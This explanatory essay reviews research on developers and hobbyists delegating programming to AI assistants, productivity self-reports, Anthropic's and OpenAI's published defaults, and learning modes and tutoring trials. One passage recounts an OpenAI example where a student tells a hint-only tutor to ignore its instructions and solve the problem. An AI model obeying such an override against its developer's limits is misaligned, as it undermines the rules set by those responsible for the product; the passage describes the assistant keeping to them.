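Staff said they used Claude in 59% of their work, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of it. They handed over tasks whose results were quick to check, throwaway code, jobs in unfamiliar areas that they expected to be simple, and work that bored them. On average, they said they wouldn't have enjoyed 44% of the work that Claude helped with, and one engineer was less likely to use Claude the more a task excited them. They mostly kept high-level design, and decisions that depend on taste or on knowing the organisation.

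That line moved between February and August, as design and planning grew from 1% of Claude Code tasks to 10% and building new features grew from 14% to 37%. One engineer compared the change to how they came to trust Google Maps, using it first only on unfamiliar routes and later for their daily commute.

Staff also estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not have happened otherwise, including interactive charts of data, small tools, and fixes for minor annoyances that nobody had found time for. Engineers elsewhere describe the same thing. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, a November 2026 company survey, about a quarter of respondents mentioned tasks they would otherwise have put off or passed to someone else. This is the easiest kind of delegation to justify when nobody would have written the code by hand, because nobody loses practice.

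### What they keep

In a much larger study, *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 448 developers at Microsoft about the role they wanted AI to play over the next one to three years and what they didn't want it to handle. Three language models sorted 1,535 answers onto a five-level scale from no AI to full automation, and two researchers who checked a sample agreed closely with the models' ratings. Developers kept the final say in 74% of the answers and would accept full automation in 16%. They were most willing to hand over testing and security checks, and least willing to hand over design, mentoring and communication.

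The developers also rated each task for its importance, how responsible they felt for the result, how demanding it was, and how much they enjoyed and identified with it. Importance made no measurable difference. Developers who felt more responsible for a task were less likely to let AI produce the work at all, with odds about 18% lower for each standard deviation. Those who identified more with a task were less likely to let AI decide without their approval, with odds about 22% lower. The effects are small, and a survey like this can't show what caused them.

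*Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (Mali, Leinonen and Edwards, 2026) summarises a survey of 481 programmers by Sergeyuk and colleagues in which enjoyment also mattered. Programmers most enjoyed writing new features and were least willing to delegate them. They most wanted to delegate tests and documentation, which they enjoyed least. Delegating tests can be a problem for people who don't read the code, because they rely on the tests, and a model's tests of its own finished code are weak evidence that the code works.

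For *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 116 software workers in Bangladesh, then observed 14 developers as each built a small web app with their own tools. No two divided the work with the agent in the same way. They most often kept project setup for themselves, because agents had installed outdated or non-existent packages. Several also kept logins and database design, where they considered mistakes too serious to risk. A bad package is easy to avoid at the start but hard to discover later, so keeping project setup makes sense even for someone who trusts the agent with everything else.

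Other choices were harder to defend, such as one developer's decision to accept code he doubted because he had already paid for the model to generate it. In the survey, only 25% read every line of AI-written code before running it, while 30% skimmed it or ran it immediately, and 93% said AI had solved a problem for them in a way they couldn't explain afterwards.

### Knowing the code through shared conventions

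Partway through each session, Latif and colleagues asked the developer to explain, fix or change something in the app they were building. Those who had written the important code themselves went straight to the right file. Three others hadn't written that code and couldn't find the file.

Two developers had typed almost nothing and were as quick as those who had written the code themselves. Their teams kept shared instruction files that the agent loaded automatically, so it organised the code in a way those developers already knew. Shared conventions can therefore provide some of the familiarity that comes from writing code. Hobbyists can easily do the same by telling an agent to arrange every project alike.

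The finding rests on two people who may have been quick for other reasons, and nobody has tested it in a trial. It also covers only one part of understanding. A familiar layout would help a programmer find the clinic's booking rules, but they still wouldn't know that the ten-minute gap is there for the nurse. There is also little reason to trust the instruction files themselves. Latif and colleagues cite a study of 238 such files that found quality problems in more than 99% of them.

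### Skill, control and ownership

Professionals disagree about whether they are losing skill and whether it matters. Some engineers in Anthropic's study missed what they used to pick up from reading documentation and code while debugging. Others worried that they would become worse at supervising Claude, a concern Bainbridge raised long ago about factory operators. A few now solve some problems by hand to maintain their skills. One engineer admitted to losing skills but expected to recover them if necessary, adding "I just don't need them anymore!" In Bangladesh, 28% of those surveyed felt their skills were eroding and 26% felt less ownership of their code.

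Employers can miss these concerns if they measure only speed and satisfaction. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 3,000 engineers at the bank BNY Mellon for *Beyond the Commit*. While 86% were satisfied with GitHub Copilot, about 60% said it saved them less than an hour a week. The researchers then interviewed 11 staff about what productivity should include. Besides finishing tasks, the staff mentioned maintaining their technical expertise and feeling that the work was theirs, two long-term factors that earlier research had mostly ignored.

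AI seems to change the experience of programming most for people who have already programmed for years. Mali and colleagues asked 48 programmers to rate 26 activities and experiences on a five-point scale, once for working with AI and once for working without it. Deep focus averaged 3.0 with AI and 4.3 without, and control over the design averaged 3.4 with AI and 4.5 without. With AI, people also said they more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do. Across all items, programmers with at least five years' experience rated working with AI 0.64 points lower than working without it. For those with less experience, the gap was only 0.10, which could easily be due to chance.

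This was a small group of volunteers, and the veterans may partly be remembering their early years fondly. But the engineers in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* changed their minds in a similar direction between October 2024 and April 2025, when the share who said AI had worsened their concentration, mental effort or feedback on their work rose from 14% to 27%. At both times, 84% said it made them more productive.

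Ownership also matters to people who have to rely on a developer. Xing, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Mentorship, Interrupted*, interviewed 15 mentors and administrators from Google Summer of Code, which introduces newcomers to open-source projects. Mentors used to judge newcomers' understanding by the code they submitted. One had recently chosen an applicant with a convincing proposal who turned out not to know how to use Git, the standard tool for recording changes to code. Another asked contributors why they had made a change and received answers written by AI. Mentors found rules about who had written the code almost impossible to enforce. Rules that contributors must be able to explain their work were easier to apply, because a mentor can ask questions, which is also a way of teaching.

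### People who build for themselves

Researchers study hobby projects much less than they study programming at work. *Vibe Coding in Practice* counted 140 motives in blogs, forums and other accounts by people who vibe code. Speed made up 62% of them, being able to make software at all 14%, and learning or experimenting 11%. People who write about their programming online are probably more often professionals than hobbyists, which would help explain speed's large lead.

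*From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) compared 162 vibe coders recruited through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Of these, 54 had no programming training, 54 had some training and 54 had professional experience. Those with no training were more drawn than the others to building software they couldn't have built otherwise. Those with some training cared more about learning and trying things out, and professionals more often used vibe coding for work.

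All three groups had a similar opinion of the code, including its faults, but they differed in how often they checked it. About 45% of the professionals said they always checked the code before using it, while the only people who said they never did had no training. Those without training weren't necessarily careless, since checking code takes knowledge they didn't have.

*Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) describes a woman who had studied educational management in Bucharest and had no background in software. After an online course, she built an app to manage school trips for herself and her colleagues. She wrote a specification, had Google's tool build the app, tested it and got the tool to correct its mistakes, some of them significant. A software company was unlikely to make an app for one school's way of running trips.

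She also knew how the trips worked and who depended on them, which an agent can't learn from code. But she had no way to judge the code, and that could matter. An app for school trips may well hold children's names and their parents' phone numbers, so it isn't low-stakes just because an amateur made it for colleagues. The study presents her app as proof that non-programmers can get the apps they need without expert help. One successful app shows that this is possible, but it is little evidence of how often it works or whether the result is safe.

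For people who don't program, the realistic alternative to delegating code to AI is usually having no program. An interviewee in *Good Vibrations?* (2025), a study of vibe coders, described telling a non-programmer that they could have an app like any other, "except it does exactly what you tell it to". The vibe coders also valued not having to learn things they considered unnecessary.

### When making the program is the point

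Other hobbyists would be disappointed to be handed a finished program, because they enjoy making it. Their hobby can be compared to playing a game, which the philosopher Bernard Suits defined in *The Grasshopper* (1978) as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Golfers could carry the ball to the hole and drop it in, but they accept the less efficient method of using a club because without it there would be no golf.

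Until recently, someone had to write the code for any new program. Many hobby projects no longer require this, so people who still write the code by hand are doing something closer to playing a game in Suits's sense, because they take on an obstacle they could avoid. Asking why they don't use an agent is a little like asking a golfer why they don't carry the ball to the hole. C. Thi Nguyen points out in *Games: Agency as Art* (2020) that players can try hard to win mainly because they enjoy the struggle. Similarly, a person may work all weekend on a chess program they have little use for.

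Hobbyists can also choose which hard parts to do themselves. Torvalds's hobby was audio effects, so having a model write the Python display tool took little away from it. The vibe coders in *Good Vibrations?* described joy and a sense of flow in the back-and-forth with the model, so someone can enjoy making things without enjoying writing code. Mali and colleagues found a drop in deep focus, but the two groups were probably comparing AI with different things. An experienced programmer compares it with a craft they have practised for years, while many vibe coders compare it with not being able to make software at all.

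Pride in the result is a separate matter. In *Achievement* (2015), the philosopher Gwen Bradford argues that an achievement requires competently bringing about a result through a difficult process. By that standard, typing two sentences and receiving a game is hardly an achievement for an experienced programmer, however good the game is. But directing an agent can be difficult too, as Thorgeirsson and colleagues' students found. Someone who spends three weekends working out what a game should be, and rejecting versions that aren't fun, has achieved something in Bradford's sense, though in game design rather than programming.

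A third group hopes to learn. They need to work through some of the difficulty, whether or not they enjoy it. They can easily slip into wanting only the program, because it arrives before they have learned much and feels like progress. Someone who started a game to learn Python and finished it without writing any Python may be happy with the game, but should count it as a different project.

People don't always know whether they enjoy writing code or what they get out of it until they try delegating. One engineer in Anthropic's study had believed they loved writing code, but discovered "I actually just enjoy what I get out of writing code". Another, after 25 years of programming, called the change the end of an era, because being good at programming was central to their satisfaction at work. A hobbyist can find out more easily than a professional, by writing one small project by hand and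 delegating the next.

### How far to trust what people say

All of these studies rely heavily on what people report about themselves. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, ran the best test of such reports. In early 2025 it recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who listed 246 real tasks on projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI.

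The slowdown itself is uncertain. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reanalysed the data with a stricter method suited to the small number of developers. It found the same 19% slowdown, but its 95% interval runs from 0.2% faster to 42% slower, so it just includes no effect. The average also can't show how often AI helped, which could have been on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks. There is stronger evidence that the developers misjudged the effect, because even the most favourable end of that interval is far below the 20% saving they thought they had made.

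METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 developers. In February, METR (2026) published the first estimates and explained why it no longer trusted the method.

| Developers | Tools | Change in time when AI was allowed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 in the first trial | Early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| 10 of the same people | Late 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
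| 47 new people | Late 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

The later estimates are probably too low. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI, and the cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also discouraged some. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks METR assigned to be done without AI. Others ran several agents at once and couldn't say how long each task had taken. METR is now considering shorter and better-paid experiments, set tasks, or assigning each developer to work either with or without AI throughout.

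Developers' refusal to work without AI is strong evidence that they value it, but not of how much time it saves. People don't always prefer the tool that gives them the best results. Balepur and colleagues' students, for example, preferred the agent although they understood their code less well.

METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent said AI made their work three times as fast, but put the increase in its value at only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. METR's explanation is that people use AI for tasks that weren't worth doing before. A researcher might use AI to make a chart in minutes and count the days it would once have taken as time saved, even though the chart hardly matters to the project. The extra 27% of work at Anthropic probably includes many tasks like this. METR's own employees, who knew about the first trial,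 reported the smallest gains. METR checked the seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could see public work from only two of them, and thought both had exaggerated.

Hours saved also don't measure how the work feels. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, 31% of the technical staff who used agents said the agents increased their mental effort, and 51% said the agents reduced it. One wrote, "I do more, but my brain gets much more tired." Answers about mental effort were almost unrelated to how many hours people said they had saved.

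Models have improved so much since early 2025 that the 19% slowdown is no guide to how coding agents affect experienced developers' speed now. But developers misjudged their speed even while recording their own time, so self-reports still call for caution, especially about skill, for which nobody in these surveys had a similar record. Someone who has delegated for a year may not notice what they have forgotten because nothing requires them to use it, while someone who feels rusty may recover within an afternoon. Reports of enjoyment are more reliable, because people can usually tell whether they enjoyed themselves. Engineers who sometimes solve a problem without Claude have a better way to judge their skill than a questionnaire, provided they notice when doing so has become harder.

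## Assistants that answer and assistants that teach

A request for code rarely shows whether the person wants a program or wants to become a better programmer. "Write me a script that sorts my photos" could come from a parent with a full phone or from a student on a Python course. Companies that make assistants have to decide what a model should do when the person's goal is unclear, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both published their answers.

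### Reliance a person would endorse

Anthropic trains its models partly on *Claude's Constitution*, a long description of how it wants them to behave, written mainly by Askell and Carlsmith. *Claude's Constitution* says Claude should not encourage people to rely on it when that isn't in their interest. It accepts reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for a piece of code might not want to learn how to write it.

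They make exceptions for people who have said they want to improve their own abilities and for cases where Claude can reasonably infer that dependence is bad for the person. Their example of the second is emotional support rather than programming.

Claude should normally treat a request for code as just a request for code. Askell and Carlsmith warn against lecturing people, being condescending about their ability to make their own decisions, and asking more questions than a simple task needs. But they also want Claude to consider a person's long-term flourishing, and they note that technology can easily serve people's short-term interests to their long-term detriment.

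Their test works well for a single request. Even after thinking about it, someone who wants their photos sorted would probably be content never to learn how the script works. The developer in Shen and Tamkin's trial who felt lazy afterwards seems not to have endorsed relying on the chatbot.

The test is harder to apply to a habit. A trainee might have an AI write 200 small programs in a year and reasonably endorse each request, because writing any one of the programs would have taught them little, but still regret the total. Claude often can't see the other 199 requests when it answers the latest one. People also need to know what they are giving up before they can endorse it, and Lehmann and colleagues found that chatbot users overestimated how much they had learned.

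### OpenAI's opposite assumption

In its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) instructs its models to assume by default that a user's long-term goals include learning and self-improvement. If a conversation seems to be heading away from those goals, the model should briefly point this out and then respect the user's decision.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user who has previously made saving for a home a priority asks for a resignation letter because they are quitting the next day. In the approved reply, the assistant mentions the savings goal before drafting anything. OpenAI counts simply supplying the letter as a violation.

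Other passages favour writing the code. The assistant should prefer an "immediately usable artifact", such as code that runs, to something the user has to finish, and it should generally comply without questioning the request. All of these are guidelines, the lowest of OpenAI's five levels of instruction, so context alone can override them. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore make different assumptions about what people want but reach nearly the same default, which is to write the code.

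The default changes when a school or company builds a tutor on top of the model. In OpenAI's example, a developer has told the assistant to tutor a ninth-grade algebra student by giving hints but not the answer. The student tells it to ignore those instructions and solve the problem. In the approved reply, the assistant keeps tutoring and asks the student how they might turn the question into an equation. OpenAI justifies this on the grounds that a developer's instructions outrank a user's, not with any claim about how people learn.

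The same example appeared in the first draft, which OpenAI published in May 2024 with *Introducing the Model Spec*. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two revisions since October 2025, in December 2025 and August 2026. Both dealt partly with teenagers, and the notes list no change to the passages on learning or code. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledge that their models don't always behave as these documents describe.

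### One request in three settings

Neither company discusses the photo script, but their documents suggest how an assistant should respond to it in different settings. The table gives one interpretation of those documents.

| Who asks | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| An adult with 4,000 holiday photos, who gives no other information | A working script and no lesson | A script that runs, with a note of any assumption, such as sorting by date |
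| An adult who has said they are learning Python and want to get better | Help that builds the skill | A short remark that a finished script would skip the practice, then whatever the person prefers |
| A 14-year-old using a school's tutoring app, which the developer has limited to hints | Hints, and openness about not writing the whole script | Hints, even if the student tells the assistant to ignore the rules |

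The adult with the holiday photos is the easy case. "Sort" could mean by date, place or person, and both companies would rather have the assistant make a sensible guess than ask a string of questions. If a coding agent runs the script itself, OpenAI also wants it to prefer actions it can undo, so it could copy the photos before moving any or do a trial run first. These precautions are about the stakes rather than learning.

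The person learning Python has asked for two things that conflict, a finished script and a skill. Askell and Carlsmith write that the situation is "different" when someone wants to improve, but they don't explain what Claude should do. Claude could write everything except the part that chooses a folder for each photo. It could also write a short script and explain every line, which might suit a beginner better if the research on worked examples is a good guide. Under OpenAI's more definite instructions, the assistant should raise the concern and then let the person choose. That choice might depend on whether they have a free day to write the script or a full phone to clear.

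In the school's app, both companies want the assistant to give hints because someone with the authority to set the rules has done so. Anthropic wants Claude to respect the reasonable product decisions of the businesses that build on it. The companies differ slightly on openness. Askell and Carlsmith consider it a fault to help with a reduced version of a task without telling the person, whereas in OpenAI's algebra example, the assistant starts on the equation without mentioning that it has been told not to give the answer.

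### Modes that leave part of the work to the person

Assistants don't have to guess whether people want to learn if people can tell them. In April 2025, Anthropic gave universities a learning mode in which Claude asks questions that guide students towards their own solution. According to Engadget's *Anthropic brings Claude's learning mode to regular users and devs*, the idea came from students who told the company that copying and pasting from a chatbot was bad for their long-term learning. That summer Anthropic opened the mode to everyone, as OpenAI had already done with a similar study mode in ChatGPT. OpenAI's mode uses guiding questions and step-by-step support, according to EdSurge's *A Principal and a Student Reviewed the New ChatGPT for Teens*. Students can turn Claude's learning mode off at any time.

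Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes two settings, called output styles, for people who want to understand the code. In the Explanatory style, Claude does the task as usual and explains its choices in short blocks labelled "Insight". Each block has two or three points and appears in the conversation, not in the program's files.

In the Learning style, Claude adds the same notes but leaves some of the code for the person to write. It writes the routine parts itself. When it reaches a design decision, it puts a "TODO(human)" comment in the file. It then tells the person what it has built, what they need to write and what they should consider, and stops. Once the person has written the missing lines, usually five to ten according to Engadget, Claude comments on them and continues.

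For the photo script, Claude might write the code that finds the files and reads their dates, then leave the person to decide what happens when two photos have the same name. That makes a good exercise because it takes only a few lines, has several reasonable answers, and could overwrite a photo if done wrong.

Some older research supports this approach. In 1990, Jeroen van Merriënboer reported that high school students who had practised by completing and modifying partly written programs were later better at writing their own than students who had practised by writing whole programs. Such exercises spare beginners much of the aimless searching that worries cognitive load theorists, but still require them to write some code.

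The Learning style leaves out important practice in working out where to start, because Claude divides the problem into parts and chooses which one the person should write. Claude may also pick a decision that a beginner isn't ready for, because design decisions tend to be the hardest part. Drew Bent, Anthropic's education lead, told Engadget that he hopes the modes will help any programmer become a "really good engineering manager", who knows how the parts fit together without writing most of them. The style is better suited to that goal than to teaching someone to write a program alone.

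People can also easily avoid the exercise. Anthropic notes that a style is an instruction to the model, so nothing enforces it, and a person can switch styles mid-session. Most of the helper agents that Claude Code starts for larger jobs don't follow the style, so they may write a lot of code without stopping. The Explanatory style requires even less of people, who can skip an Insight block as easily as any other text.

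### Whether withholding answers helps

OpenAI's *Learning Never Stops* (2026) supports its case for AI tutoring with research on human tutors. It cites the psychologist Benjamin Bloom, who argued in 1984 that one-to-one tutoring could produce exceptional gains, and a later review of 89 randomised studies. But a human tutor can notice when a student is pretending to understand, and the student can't easily end the session.

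Hamsa Bastani and colleagues made a more direct comparison in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (*PNAS*, 2025). They randomly assigned whole classes at a Turkish high school to three ways of practising mathematics. Contractor and Reyes give the number of students as 839. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised problems, and then they took an exam without books or laptops.

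During practice, some classes had only their notes and textbook. A second group also had a plain chat window running GPT-4, and a third had a tutor version of GPT-4 that gave hints but wouldn't reveal the answer. The table compares both AI groups with the classes that had no AI.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-4 | 48% higher | 17% lower |
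| Tutor version with hints | 127% higher | No clear difference |

The percentages are relative to the average score of the classes without AI, so they aren't percentage points. Students with the plain version often just asked for the answer. Afterwards they didn't think they had learned less, and students with the tutor version thought they had done better on the exam than they had.

The trial is good evidence that a tutor version can prevent the harm that a plain chatbot does. It is weaker evidence that withholding the answer prevented the harm, because the two versions were also given different information. Teachers supplied the tutor version with the correct solution to every problem, along with common mistakes and advice on how to respond to them. Plain GPT-4 had none of this and got the answer right only about half the time. A model from late 2026 would rarely get school mathematics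 wrong, so students with a plain chatbot would now get better answers, though they could still copy them.

Students also didn't learn more from the tutor version than from the textbook. They more than doubled their practice scores with the tutor, but did about as well on the exam as students who had practised without AI. A teacher who looked only at the practice scores would have overestimated how much the tutor helped students learn.

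Bassner and colleagues made a similar comparison in programming in 2026, giving introductory students at the Technical University of Munich a 90-minute Java exercise. Some students had Iris, an AI tutor that gives advice but doesn't write the code; others had unrestricted ChatGPT, and the rest had no AI. As Contractor and Reyes summarise the results, both AI groups scored higher on the exercise. On a supervised test without AI, neither group had learned more than the students who had no AI. The effect sizes were −0.07 for Iris and −0.01 for ChatGPT, so there was practically no difference between the two tools. Mayr adds that students in both AI groups felt less frustrated.

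This trial found neither the harm that Bastani and colleagues had seen with a plain chatbot nor any advantage from withholding code. However, it lasted only one session, and the analysis included only 275 of the 452 students assigned to groups. With roughly 90 students in each group, the trial could easily have missed an effect of 0.2 in either direction. Both trials suggest that hints help people do better in practice with little or no harm to their learning, but not that hints teach them more than working alone.

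*Navigating Compiler Errors with AI Assistance* (Pankiewicz and Baker, 2024), an older study, was more encouraging about hints. Some students on a university programming course got hints from GPT-4 whenever the compiler rejected their code, but only in the first half of each module's problems. The results were mixed while the hints were available. In the second half, these students did better than students who had never had hints on five of the six most common types of error. They also reported more focus and less confusion and frustration.

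Hints about errors may be more useful than hints in general, because they arrive when the person has made a mistake and needs to understand it. The switch-off may also have helped by making students use what they had learned within the same module. Study mode and the Learning style stay on unless the person turns them off.

A 2026 experiment with beginners tested something closer to a learning mode, inside the code editor Cursor. This was the trial in *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt"* in which some students had to explain themselves before the AI would help. The researcher, Sankaranarayanan, then switched the AI off and asked everyone to find and fix a race condition, a fault that depends on which of two simultaneous operations finishes first. Mayr gives the results:

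| Access to AI while building the program | Students who fixed the fault |
|---|---|
| None | 18 of 26 (69%) |
| Only after explaining | 16 of 26 (62%) |
| Unrestricted | 6 of 26 (23%) |

The gap between the last two groups is unlikely to be due to chance, but the gap between the first two could easily be. Once again, the restriction seems to have prevented most of a loss without producing a gain over working alone. These students still got AI-written code after they had explained themselves, so requiring them to think first was enough to prevent the loss without withholding code. Mayr also describes DBox, a system in which a learner and a model build a solution together step by step. In a trial with 24 people, participants learned more with DBox than in the comparison condition.

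Teachers may be able to design better tools than a company's general-purpose study mode. In Li and colleagues' trial, students did gain from tools their own teachers designed. A teacher knows what the class has covered and what will be on the exam, whereas study mode has to work for everybody.

### Who should have to ask

A company that offers a learning mode still has to choose a default. Anthropic and OpenAI have both made answering the default for adults, and there are good arguments for and against that choice.

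The case for answering is that most people want the work done. Someone who hires a plumber doesn't expect a lesson in plumbing, and an adult who asks for a script usually wants to get on with something else. If Claude Code responded to every request with an exercise, it would waste the time of experienced programmers who have written that kind of code many times. It would also decide for adults what they ought to learn, which is the paternalism that Askell and Carlsmith warn against.

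Withholding answers may not work, because a person who wants one can open another assistant, much as people in Shen and Tamkin's pilots secretly used AI. An assistant that gives only hints can also be a bad tutor, as one of Bergh and colleagues' students found.

The case against this default is that people who need a learning mode may be the least likely to turn it on. In Yi and colleagues' study, many students copied answers even though their pay depended partly on what they learned. In Balepur and colleagues' study, students preferred the agent, although they had understood more after using the chatbot. A beginner may not know that the Learning style exists. People who set a style in Claude Code's settings file can also miss it by accident, because writing "learning" instead of "Learning" gives them the Default style.

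Defaults strongly influence what people do, even when they are free to change them. In 2001, the economists Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea found that many more employees joined a company's retirement plan when the company enrolled them automatically and let them opt out than when they had to sign up. An assistant has to start with some setting, so a company that leaves the choice to its users still influences most of them. Companies that sell assistants also have little financial reason to make people need those assistants less.

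The disagreement is partly about whether a person's choice in the moment shows what they want. A student who asks for the answer at midnight may care more about passing the course than about going to bed, but choose bed anyway. People who favour a teaching default think it helps the student with the goal they care about more. Opponents reply that a company can't know which goal that is, and that adults are entitled to put sleep ahead of the course.

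Most people accept that adults may make children do exercises they would rather skip. OpenAI has adopted a different default for teenagers than for adults. Its *ChatGPT for Teens* describes protections that apply automatically to users aged 13 to 17, based on the age they give or the age OpenAI's systems estimate. According to TechRadar's *Not every student has someone at home who can help*, these include steering students who ask for finished homework towards working it out. EdSurge describes a related feature, Homework Reminders, which is meant to recognise when a teenager is trying to shortcut an assignment.

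Age is only a rough guide to what someone wants to learn. A 16-year-old may want a photo script during the summer holidays without caring how it works, and could word the request exactly like a school exercise. A 40-year-old retraining as a programmer gets the adult default, although copying code may harm them more than it would the teenager.

An assistant could instead write the code by default and, if the person seems to be learning, ask once whether they want to write part of it. It could then follow their answer for the rest of the project. Answering would take an uninterested person a few seconds, and both companies' documents seem to allow this approach. Jin and colleagues' add-on for vague questions suggests that a small intervention can change how people use an assistant, but the students who used it had come to learn. It's less clear that one question would change what someone does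 close to a deadline.

The trials support a teaching default more strongly for school students than for adults. Students take exams without AI, a teacher can set the rules, and Bastani and colleagues' results show how much a plain chatbot can harm their learning. For adults, the harm depends on whether they needed the skill, and trials have yet to show that a hint-giving assistant teaches them more than working without one. Someone who wants to learn Python from the photo script could turn on the Learning style, or ask for one worked example and then write the script without help.
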